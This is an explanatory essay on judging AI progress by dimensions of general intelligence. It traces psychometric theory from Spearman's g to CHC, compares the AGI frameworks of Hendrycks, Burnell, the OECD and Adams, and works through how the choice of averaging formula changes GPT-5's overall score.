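# Judging AI progress by the dimensions of general intelligence, from theory of mind to hand-eye coordination

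## What it means to divide general intelligence into dimensions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means an AI system with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. Researchers disagree about the exact definition and about how to tell whether a system meets it. One method is to divide general intelligence into dimensions (named abilities such as memory or spatial perception), test a system on each one, and compare its results with those of people who took the same tests. Psychologists had been dividing human intelligence this way for most of a century before the term AGI existed.

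Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any kind of operation. In 2001 Shane Legg, who did not know Gubrud's paper, coined the term again for a book by Ben Goertzel, which appeared in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts this history. Unlike Gubrud's definition, the one in Goertzel's book requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding", which a system might lack while doing all the work Gubrud had in mind. Anyone judging the September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived first needs to decide which definition to use.

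Imagine a system that proves theorems most mathematicians could not, but picks the wrong chair when asked which one in a photograph of a living room would be on the left of a person sitting on the sofa. Its overall intelligence is hard to judge, and averaging the two results gives a middling number that describes neither. This example is invented, but real systems have been uneven in the same way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 all ten available points for mathematics and four out of ten for visual processing.

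Reporting the two results separately is more informative, but it assumes that mathematics and spatial perception are two abilities, rather than one or many. The grounds for such divisions come from two traditions of research on people.

### Tests that rise and fall together

One of these traditions began with school marks. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the others. At a boys' preparatory school, he compared rankings in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two musical notes apart. Correlations range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. All fifteen correlations between these rankings were positive, from 0.40 to 0.83. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling notes apart (0.40).

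Spearman thought these raw figures too low, because errors of measurement blur any real connection. He corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by a measure of how well each set of measurements agreed with itself:

true correlation = r(p,q) / √( r(p,p) × r(q,q) )

Here r(p,q) is the observed correlation between abilities p and q, and r(p,p) and r(q,q) are the correlations between repeated measurements of the same ability. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36, so the formula gives 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.00. This is the correct value because both had aimed at the same bands.

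When Spearman applied the formula to village schoolchildren, it raised the correlation between ratings of their intelligence and tests of their senses from 0.38 to 1.01. He took the true value to be 1 and concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities all draw on "some common fundamental Function", which psychologists now call the general factor, or g. This was weak evidence for so broad a claim, because he tested only 24 children and the correction more than doubled the raw figure. Spearman himself wanted far more corroboration. Researchers have repeatedly found positive correlations among mental tests, a pattern that has held up much better than Spearman's correction.

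Later psychologists needed more than one factor to explain the pattern, and a small invented table shows why. Suppose several hundred people take four tests, with these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Reading | Mental rotation | Map reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Reading | 0.72 | – | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Mental rotation | 0.36 | 0.32 | – | 0.72 |
| Map reading | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.72 | – |

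Every correlation is positive, as Spearman would expect. But if g were the only thing the tests had in common, each correlation would equal the product of the two tests' "loadings", where a loading is a test's correlation with g. The vocabulary–reading correlation times the rotation–map correlation would then equal the vocabulary–rotation correlation times the reading–map correlation, because both are the product of the same four loadings. The first product is 0.52 and the second is 0.13, so a single factor cannot have produced this table.

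Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods for finding a few unobserved variables that would reproduce such a table. Two are enough here, a verbal factor with loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary and 0.8 for reading, and a spatial factor with loadings of 0.8 for mental rotation and 0.9 for map reading. The two factors must also correlate at 0.5, so that vocabulary and mental rotation, for instance, correlate at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. The correlation between the factors means that people who are good with words also tend to be somewhat better than average at spatial tasks, and g, a general factor above the two, would account for it.

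Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, extends this picture to the whole range of ability tests. It has three levels. Narrow abilities, such as finding the rule behind a series or scanning a complicated picture, are at the bottom. These are grouped into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and g is at the top. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) reports an analysis of 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. The analysis produced ten broad factors and a large general factor, on which the tests loaded between 0.25 and 0.86.

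Horn and Carroll disagreed about g, the general factor, even though their theories share the name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC). Richard Woodcock, a test author, brokered the name in 1999 for practical reasons, and according to McGrew both men were soon unhappy with it. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain. Carroll suspected it had a biological basis but allowed that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". Critics have also complained of circular reasoning, because test designers built one leading battery around the theory and then used its results to confirm the theory. McGrew, who worked on that battery, considers the complaint out of date. He points to a later analysis of tests from six batteries, in which the CHC classification held for all but one of 66 tests.

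Spearman's correlations can also be explained without a general ability. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes the "sampling" model, which goes back to Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike. In this model, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that overlap is enough to make their scores correlate. Vocabulary and map reading might both depend on attention, for example. Geary (2025), in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*, regards the three-level hierarchy as accepted but thinks g may be only a summary variable. If so, two people with similar g scores could have rather different strengths and weaknesses.

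For judging AI, it probably matters more that all these correlations describe how abilities vary together across people. If a person is excellent at mathematics, an examiner can guess with modest confidence that they will also understand a floor plan. The human data don't justify the same guess about a machine, and whether a common factor appears across AI systems is a separate empirical question.

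### Abilities that injury separates

Carroll trusted factor analysis more for separating abilities than for grouping them. He reasoned that two tests probably depend on different processes if people's scores on them are uncorrelated, but that it is much less safe to infer from correlated scores that the processes are the same. Abilities that are correlated in healthy people may still be separable, and cognitive scientists test for this with experiments and by studying patients with brain damage.

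One of the best-known cases concerns spatial perception and hand-eye coordination. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes a patient, D.F., who could not recognise shapes by sight. When researchers showed her a slot set at various angles, her reports of the angle had little or no relation to the true angle. Yet when asked to put a card through the slot, she did so easily, and her hand began turning the right way as soon as it moved.

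This result alone might only mean that describing an angle is harder than acting on it. A second patient, R.V., makes that explanation unlikely. R.V. could easily tell irregular flat objects apart but placed her fingers badly when gripping them, so they often slipped from her grasp. D.F. could not tell such objects apart but gripped them at stable points. Psychologists call this pair of opposite failures a double dissociation.

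Experiments on healthy people support the same conclusion. Milner describes one in which researchers used magnetic pulses to disturb small areas of the brain. Disturbing an area that D.F. had lost impaired grasping only when people had to wait before reaching for the object, while disturbing an area in the other visual pathway impaired both immediate and delayed grasping. D.F. could no longer fit her grip to an object's size after a two-second delay, while healthy people still could after thirty seconds.

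Researchers dispute how much this proves about the structure of the mind. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, argue that D.F. is not the mirror image of patients like R.V., because she reaches and grasps poorly for things at the edge of her vision. One possible reason is that she also has some damage in the other pathway. More generally, researchers have traditionally read a double dissociation as evidence that the mind has separate modules, but according to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, this assumption has drawn extensive criticism. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that double dissociations can arise even in distributed networks with no separable parts.

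A list of dimensions can still be valid despite these objections, because it depends only on the weaker claim that one ability can fail while the other works. The cases of D.F. and R.V. establish this, at least for simple objects straight ahead. So if an AI system correctly reports the angle of a slot, we can't conclude that a robot running the same system could post a card through it.

### What a system accomplishes and how

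Both traditions study people, whose brains are broadly alike, but AI systems may reach the same answers by very different means. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) sets out a useful distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out those steps. In the living-room example, the problem is to work out from a photograph where things would appear from the sofa. At the algorithmic level, one system might build a three-dimensional model of the room and rotate it, while another might match the photograph to similar ones from its training. Either could run on many kinds of chip.

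Most people who design tests of AI against human abilities score only what the system accomplishes. Burnell and colleagues do so explicitly, to avoid favouring any particular way of building a system. For example, short-term and long-term memory are mechanisms of the human brain, and a machine might keep track of information well without either, so they propose to measure how well it keeps track. This approach is also practical because companies often do not disclose how their systems work internally.

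Scoring only the answers doesn't show how a system reached them. The system that rotates a model and the one that matches photographs could get the same mark on a hundred ordinary rooms, but only the first might cope with a room unlike any in its training. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system may solve broad tasks through "compensatory strategies", and they use many narrow tests, each aimed at a single ability, to address this. But these tests also score answers, so they make a roundabout solution less likely without ruling it out. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes ways to examine the algorithm, such as studying systematic errors, and its physical realisation, by intervening on a model's artificial neurons. Such work can supplement a score, but few frameworks include it.

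### Terms for judging a score

A test score is usually the only evidence of an ability, so the quality of the test matters. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is named after. A test of spatial perception that describes rooms in long, tangled sentences would have poor construct validity, because a low score might only reflect poor reading.

Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or very similar items. If the room photographs and their answers were on the web before training, the system may be recalling the answers. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test questions kept private and the results audited by an independent party.

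A shortcut is a way to get the right answer without using the ability being tested. If the lamp stands on a table in nine photographs out of ten, a system can score 90% on "where is the lamp?" without looking at the photographs. Unlike contamination, a shortcut can work on questions the system has never seen, so keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent it. Varying their format and content helps, and Burnell and colleagues ask for that too.

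A human baseline is the set of results from people who took the same test as the AI system under the same conditions. Results from people who had ten seconds per photograph and no ruler would not be a fair baseline for a system that could run measuring software. The baseline also depends on who takes the test. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would set a lower bar for room layouts than architects would.

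A cognitive profile shows a system's results on every dimension side by side, usually against a human baseline. The profile is jagged if the results are far above human level on some dimensions and far below it on others, as with a system that can prove theorems but cannot find a chair.

Five dimensions deserve particularly close study because people often name them as marks of a general mind and they range from well tested to barely defined. Psychologists have long had standard tasks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend. Hendrycks and colleagues include it under reasoning, one of their ten components of general intelligence. Spatial perception also has many established tests. Time perception, which covers the order of events, how long they last and how much time has passed, has no heading of its own among the ten components.

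Hand-eye coordination, using sight to guide a movement while it is under way, is easy to observe, but its place in general intelligence is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills out because they want to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". R.V.'s case casts doubt on that distinction, because her trouble grasping objects came from brain damage. Intentionality is the hardest of the five to pin down. In philosophy it means being about something, as a thought of Paris is about Paris, and it is distinct from intention, or acting on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues do not list it, and philosophers disagree about what behaviour, if any, would show that a machine has it.

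## How lists of dimensions are drawn up and where they differ

Before testing an AI system dimension by dimension, researchers have to decide what the dimensions are. Four groups drew up lists starting from different bodies of research on people, and they classified theory of mind, space, time and hand-eye coordination differently.

### What the lists start from

The oldest of the four lists came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues, including Ben Goertzel, described it in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2011). They wanted a roadmap that many research groups could share, and they modelled it on child development. The psychologist Jean Piaget had described stages running from an infant's reaching and grasping to an adolescent's reasoning about hypothetical events. Lev Vygotsky had stressed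 what children gain from other people, such as speech, help with tasks slightly beyond them, and tools like books and calculators. Adams and colleagues used the two theories as the axes of a map and placed test scenarios on it. In one scenario, a robot enters an unfamiliar house, finds the kitchen and makes coffee to the householder's taste.

To choose tasks for these scenarios, they listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, learning, reasoning, communication, social interaction and "actuation", which covers movement, from copying a posture to crossing a room without hitting the furniture. Theory of mind comes under "modeling self and other". The sample task for it is a false-belief task, in which the AI system has to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will think or do. Ben puts a red ball in a red box, then moves it to a blue box while Sam is out of the room, and the system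 has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

Adams and colleagues called the list rough and intuitive, because they thought cognitive science could not yet supply anything close to a complete one. Having a broad list before choosing a test environment mattered more to them than completeness. Researchers who start with the environment can too easily pick only the tasks that suit it.

Hendrycks and colleagues, including McGrew, count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use CHC theory, which is based on intelligence tests, to spell out what such an adult can do. They score systems out of 100, with ten points for each of ten domains. Three domains concern memory (working memory, and the storage and retrieval of long-term memories) and two concern the senses (visual and auditory processing). The other five are mathematics,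 speed, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, and reading and writing.

One drawback of starting from CHC theory is that factor analysis can only sort tests already given to people, so it will miss an ability that test designers neglected, however much that ability matters in daily life. Hendrycks and colleagues also added entries with AI products in mind, such as how natural a system's synthetic voice sounds, which they include under auditory processing.

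Burnell and colleagues, who did their work at Google DeepMind, drew on a wider range of evidence: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. They propose eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer commands
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and monitoring it
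- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a habitual response

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which each require several basic faculties at once. Some of their divisions follow the same logic as the cases of D.F. and R.V. For example, they separate detecting contrast and colour from recognising objects because there is evidence that one ability can be impaired in people while the other stays intact. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

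The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, made its list for a more practical reason. It wanted to work out which human capabilities will be too difficult for machines to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education people will need as a result. More than 50 experts helped develop the list, called the AI Capability Indicators, over five years as part of the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project. Three of the nine indicators concern seeing and acting in the physical world: vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The other six are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. Each indicator is a scale of five levels, with full human ability at the top. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness, which it described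 in a technical report but left out of the published set.

*Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025) explains why the OECD listed abilities rather than jobs or tasks. A modern economy contains thousands of distinct work tasks, most of which require several abilities at once, whereas a list of basic abilities can be short enough for policymakers to follow. The OECD used test results where it could find them and expert judgement elsewhere.

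The OECD published the indicators in June 2025 as a beta version, with ratings of AI as of November 2024. It planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. Around that time, in its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, it still called them a beta version and made keeping them up to date a priority for the year. In May 2026 the OECD used the same nine domains to estimate how close AI comes to meeting the requirements of different occupations.

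### Where the five dimensions end up

The table compares the three most recent lists. It has a separate row for intention, because people easily confuse it with intentionality.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Reasoning (2 points in 100) | Social cognition | Social interaction; problem solving |
| Intentionality (being about something) | No entry | No entry | No entry |
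| Intention (acting on purpose) | No entry; planning comes nearest | Own goals under executive functions; other people's intentions under theory of mind | Own goals under creativity and robotic intelligence; other people's intentions under social interaction and problem solving |
| Space | Visual processing; working memory; mathematics (geometry) | Perception; memory; executive functions; problem solving | Vision; problem solving; robotic intelligence |
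| Time | General knowledge; long-term memory storage; auditory processing (rhythm) | Perception (rhythm); memory; problem solving | Problem solving |
| Hand-eye coordination | Left out, apart from moving an on-screen pointer (speed) | Motor control and computer control, under generation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence |

All three lists include theory of mind, but they group it with different abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a kind of reasoning, alongside deduction and planning, and give it two points, the same as calculus. In their sample question, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and takes it to the cashier. The crisps are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know that. Burnell and colleagues group theory of mind with reading facial expressions and with social skills such as negotiation and persuasion.

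The OECD covers theory of mind in two scales written by different authors. The social interaction scale lists the lack of theory of mind as a reason why AI cannot infer what people intend. The problem-solving scale includes theory-of-mind reasoning in level 3.

These placements affect what a good score would mean. A system that can answer the question about Mary from two written sentences might still have no prospect of reaching the top of the OECD's social interaction scale, which requires a body, a lasting identity and the ability to follow a group of people as events unfold.

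Only the OECD includes the word "intentionality", and it uses the word in a different sense, to mean intention. At the top of its creativity scale, an AI system "achieves intentionality" by deciding what to make and when, driven by its own goals. Burnell and colleagues have an entry for setting and maintaining goals, and they count working out other people's intentions as part of theory of mind. Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can plan towards a goal, but in their sample task they give it the goal, a 14-day trip to three cities.

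No list has an entry for intentionality in the philosophical sense. The closest entry is probably "thought generation", which Burnell and colleagues list under generation. They concede that a system's thoughts "may be difficult or impossible to evaluate".

All three lists split spatial abilities among several categories. Burnell and colleagues put seeing where an object is under perception, remembering where it was under memory, mentally rotating an image under executive functions, and reasoning about positions under problem solving. Working out which chair would be on the left of a person on the sofa could fall under either of the last two. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count it as a test of working memory, because they include a similar question there about whether the refrigerator is to the left or right of someone facing the kitchen window. They put mental rotation and mazes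 under visual processing. None of the three lists therefore gives a single score for spatial perception.

Abilities that involve time are also scattered across different entries. Burnell and colleagues have entries for remembering the order of events, for reasoning about order and duration, and for remembering to do something at a particular moment. Hendrycks and colleagues ask, as a test of general knowledge, whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. None of the lists has an entry for noticing how much time has passed. A system could answer questions about how long bread takes to bake but be unable to tell how long a loaf has been in the oven.

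The OECD comes closest to listing hand-eye coordination directly. Its manipulation scale covers movement, feedback from sight and touch, and the thinking needed to plan and adjust what the hand does. Burnell and colleagues put seeing under perception and moving under generation, and neither of their composite faculties specifically joins the two. R.V., who could tell objects apart but gripped them badly, would pass a test of object recognition. A test of motor control would reveal her difficulty only if she had to guide her hand by sight.

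### Why the lists differ

The choice of source theory explains much of the difference. Another possible source is Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which Adams and colleagues mention. Gardner's eight intelligences are linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, spatial, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalist. A list that weighted these equally would give bodily skill and spatial ability an eighth of the total each. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost nothing to bodily skill, two points to visual reasoning and one to scanning a complex image. An AI system that could not pick up a cup would look much further from general intelligence on a list based on Gardner's theory than on theirs.

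The lists also differ in how finely they divide abilities. The lists by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Burnell and colleagues both have ten headings, which makes them look more alike than they are. Three of the domains in the Hendrycks list are forms of memory. The Burnell list has a single memory faculty, and working memory is listed as an executive function. Mathematics is a whole domain in the Hendrycks list, but in the Burnell list it is one kind of reasoning and one kind of problem solving.

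Coarse divisions are easy to read but can hide large differences. In its *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025), the OECD put both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sony's social robot AIBO at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but was much worse at solving social problems.

Fine divisions cause a different problem, because each entry needs a test that isolates it. Burnell and colleagues list learning and memory separately but acknowledge that the two may be hard to tell apart in tests. A system that cannot answer a question about a document it read an hour ago may have forgotten the answer or never learned it.

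What belongs on a list also depends partly on its purpose, as with speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their total score. Burnell and colleagues agree that it is partly cognitive, but because it also depends on the hardware and the network, they propose measuring it across all the faculties instead of making it one of them.

The OECD has a separate scale for creativity. Burnell and colleagues do not treat it as a separate faculty, because judgements of quality are subjective and because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general. They do test abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking.

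The OECD needed to include physical manipulation because it is interested in jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues did not need to, and they warn that their score does not directly predict automation. Leaving out manual skills is reasonable for their purpose, but their list would be a poor guide to how AI will affect the jobs of cooks or cleaners.

### Whether a list can be complete

Even an incomplete list of dimensions can be enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence, since the system only has to fail at one thing that general intelligence requires. But passing every test shows that a system has general intelligence only if the list omits nothing important.

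Completeness is especially important for Hendrycks and colleagues because they say that a score of 100% signifies AGI. Burnell and colleagues include that work among efforts that "fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition". Comparing the two lists partly supports this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for cooperation or negotiation, for example, or for metacognition, although they do test whether a system avoids making things up.

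Burnell and colleagues do not cover touch, smell or the perception of temperature in detail because they say the importance of these senses for intelligent behaviour is unclear. But they also say that all three could be highly useful to a system that helps with cooking, which weakens their reason for not covering them in detail.

Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that their ten faculties capture the key capabilities a system needs to be both highly general and highly capable, a claim that researchers could test. If a kitchen robot matched ordinary adults on all ten but kept burning onions because it could not smell them, that would be evidence that the list lacks something, provided the tests were sound. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how the faculties relate to performance on real tasks.

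They respond to the criticism that the taxonomy is incomplete by calling it "very much a starting point". They did not aim to give a definitive account of cognition, and they expect to revise the list. This position is reasonable if the goal is to find a system's strengths and weaknesses. It fits less well with their remark that a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the human sample "across the entire cognitive space", though they add that such a result would need further scrutiny.

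Revising a list also creates a problem, because a system that met the old standard may fail the new one. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote their definition partly to stop AGI from being "a constantly moving goalpost". The OECD argues that human abilities are relatively fixed, so a framework based on them should stay stable while AI changes. But theories of those abilities have changed a good deal since Spearman proposed a single general factor.

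Adams and colleagues claimed the least for their list of 14 areas. They thought a system could most likely reach human-level intelligence without some of them, or have them all and still fall short.

Intelligence can be defined without a list of abilities. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it, roughly, as the average reward a system achieves across all possible environments that give rewards, with simpler environments counting for more. This definition leaves no ability out, because any ability that helps a system earn rewards somewhere raises its average. But Adams and colleagues objected that it does not define human-level intelligence. People do best in the kinds of environment in which human intelligence develops, and researchers had largely failed to describe those environments formally. Defining human-level intelligence therefore still requires a description of what people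 can do, which the lists are meant to provide.

### Abilities that people lack

A list made from human abilities will also miss things that only machines can do. Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that do not fit their taxonomy. They give two existing examples: perception by LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and the direct generation of images.

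Abilities that people lack cannot be requirements for AGI if human ability is the standard, but they can complicate the comparison with people. A robot may judge distances well with LiDAR but poorly from an ordinary picture. Whether it has human-level depth perception then depends on which sensors the examiner allows.

Text raises the same difficulty for almost every test of a language model. People read by seeing print or feeling braille, whereas a language model receives text directly, as numerical codes for short strings of characters. The model doesn't have to pick out letters and words in an image, but this form of input also loses information, and Burnell and colleagues cite models' trouble with spelling as a symptom. They include text perception in their taxonomy even though people have no direct equivalent. For AGI, they require at minimum that a system understand a text at least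 as well as a person who reads it.

Hendrycks and colleagues give three of their 100 points for producing images and short videos. One sample task is to generate a short video of somebody typing on a keyboard. Their standard is a well-educated adult, but few such adults could do that without a camera or software, so they might not score 100 themselves.

The OECD calls an AI system quantitatively superhuman if it does what people do but faster, more accurately or with more data, and qualitatively superhuman if it does something people cannot do at all. The OECD's current scales stop at human ability, but it may extend them to cover qualitatively superhuman systems. The omission matters for the OECD's purposes because an employer may want a machine specifically to do what no employee can.

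## How scores on many dimensions become a profile or a single number

Testing a system on every dimension in a list produces ten or more scores. Researchers can show them side by side as a cognitive profile or combine them into one number. The same ten scores for GPT-5 give 57%, 49% or zero, depending on the formula.

### Profiles measured against people

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol that produces a profile rather than a single number. Researchers first test the system on a range of held-out (private) tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

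If 1,000 adults take the attention tasks and the system scores higher than 300 of them, it is at the 30th percentile. Burnell and colleagues would call this a significant weakness because it is below the median. They would expect the system to struggle in at least some real situations, however well it did on the other nine faculties.

Percentiles put different tests on a common scale, but they can mislead when people's results are bunched together. If nearly all adults answer at least 48 of 50 questions correctly, a system that answers 47 correctly will rank near the bottom. Percentiles also stop rising once a system outperforms everyone, so they can't show how far ahead it is.

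Requiring a system to score above the adult median on all ten faculties sets a standard that most adults would not meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,000 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only about one adult in eleven would.

Burnell and colleagues want researchers to report the uncertainty around each result, and they name three main sources. The tasks may be poor or too alike, they may not isolate the faculty they are meant to test, and the system may answer the same question differently each time. If the system outscored 250 people on one run and 400 on the next, reporting only the 30th percentile would make the result look more precise than it is.

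The three profiles in their paper describe hypothetical systems. To get real tests built, Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle launched a hackathon on 17 March 2026, with $200,000 in prizes. Burnell and colleagues announced that it covered the five faculties that most lacked good tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entries closed on 16 April, and the results were due on 1 June.

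The hackathon produced tests, but it apparently has not led to a measured profile of a real system. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* is an account by an entrant whose team won the prize for executive functions, and *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry on the same faculty. Entrants could run their tests on leading models through Kaggle, but a full profile would also require the human sample and tests of the other five faculties.

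### Adding up the points

Hendrycks and colleagues do produce a single number, by adding up the points for their ten domains. They don't compare the system with a sample of people, and anyone can carry out the assessment by hand. These are their results for two OpenAI models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
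| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no published scores on this scale for any 2026 model. GPT-5's 57% is therefore not an estimate of how close current systems are to AGI.

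Adding up the points amounts to taking the arithmetic mean, which is one member of a family called generalised means. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10 ]^(1/p)

The exponent p determines how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, which for GPT-5 is 5.7 out of 10, or 57%. When p is 1/2, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. The square roots of GPT-5's scores average about 2.215, which gives 4.9 when squared, or 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its score for long-term memory storage is zero.

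The next table shows how much depends on that one score. The last column gives the results if GPT-5 had earned one point for memory storage and its other scores were unchanged.

| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Memory storage 0 | Memory storage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 57% | 58% |
| Generalised mean (p = 1/2) | 49% | 54% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 49% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 37% |
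| Lowest score only | 0% | 10% |

The formulas differ in which gains they count as equal. With the arithmetic mean, a point is worth the same in every domain, so excellent mathematics can offset a complete lack of memory. With an exponent of 1/2, going from 0 to 1 in one domain is worth as much as going from 4 to 9 in another. With the geometric mean, doubling a score is worth the same anywhere, so going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 5 to 10, and a zero in any domain makes the overall score zero.

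Neither the geometric nor the arithmetic mean describes GPT-5 well. The geometric mean is zero, which is too low, since a system that stores no new memories can still prove a theorem in one sitting. It is also zero for GPT-4, so it doesn't show any of the progress between the two models. The arithmetic mean is too high for judging whether a system could learn a job over several months, because that takes lasting memory, and skill in mathematics can't make up for the lack of it.

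Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single exponent by averaging the results for every exponent from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4 scores 7% on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24%. (Fourati uses an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, slightly above the published 57%.) A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would have an arithmetic mean of 90% but a coherence score below 40%.

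Fourati argues that imbalance should be penalised because abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. This is plausible for many tasks. Fourati also cites the positive correlations among human abilities as a sign that they reinforce each other. This is less convincing, because the sampling model explains the same correlations by overlap between the tests alone.

The coherence score also has a technical weakness. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends heavily on the number chosen. With the ten scores in the table, using a thousandth of the maximum score gives 31%, and using a billionth gives 8%. The choice also affects the coherence score, but less, because that score averages over many exponents.

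Fourati supports the measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the puzzles, closer to the model's 24% on the measure than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on another hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and an easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

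Fourati also calculated the coherence score for four other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply in how evenly they scored across benchmarks. Those calculations used 17 existing benchmarks instead of the ten domains, so the four models can't be added to the comparison between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the arithmetic mean alongside the coherence score.

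### Grouping and weighting the dimensions

The total also depends on how finely a list divides abilities. Three of the ten domains are forms of memory, and GPT-5 scored 4, 0 and 4 on them. Combining them into one domain, scored by their average, would leave eight domains and raise GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57% to 65% without any improvement in its memory. Its geometric mean would rise from zero to 58%, because the zero would be averaged with the two 4s.

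Dividing abilities more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for finding rules and nothing for adaptation (working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback). When Fourati took the geometric mean of these five results, the reasoning score fell from 70% to 5%. With the weights Hendrycks and colleagues use, it was still only 19%, even though adaptation counts for just one of the ten points. Formulas that penalize weaknesses therefore need a particularly good justification for how abilities are divided.

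Equal weights are a choice as well. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, give half the weight to the body. LAPITHS is their framework for judging whether an AI system works like a human mind, and one of its measures is generality:

generality = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive domains) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor ability)

The four cognitive domains are quantitative knowledge, reasoning, visual processing and language. Sensorimotor ability includes movement and senses such as touch and smell. A system gets 1 for covering a domain, 0.5 for covering it partially and 0 otherwise.

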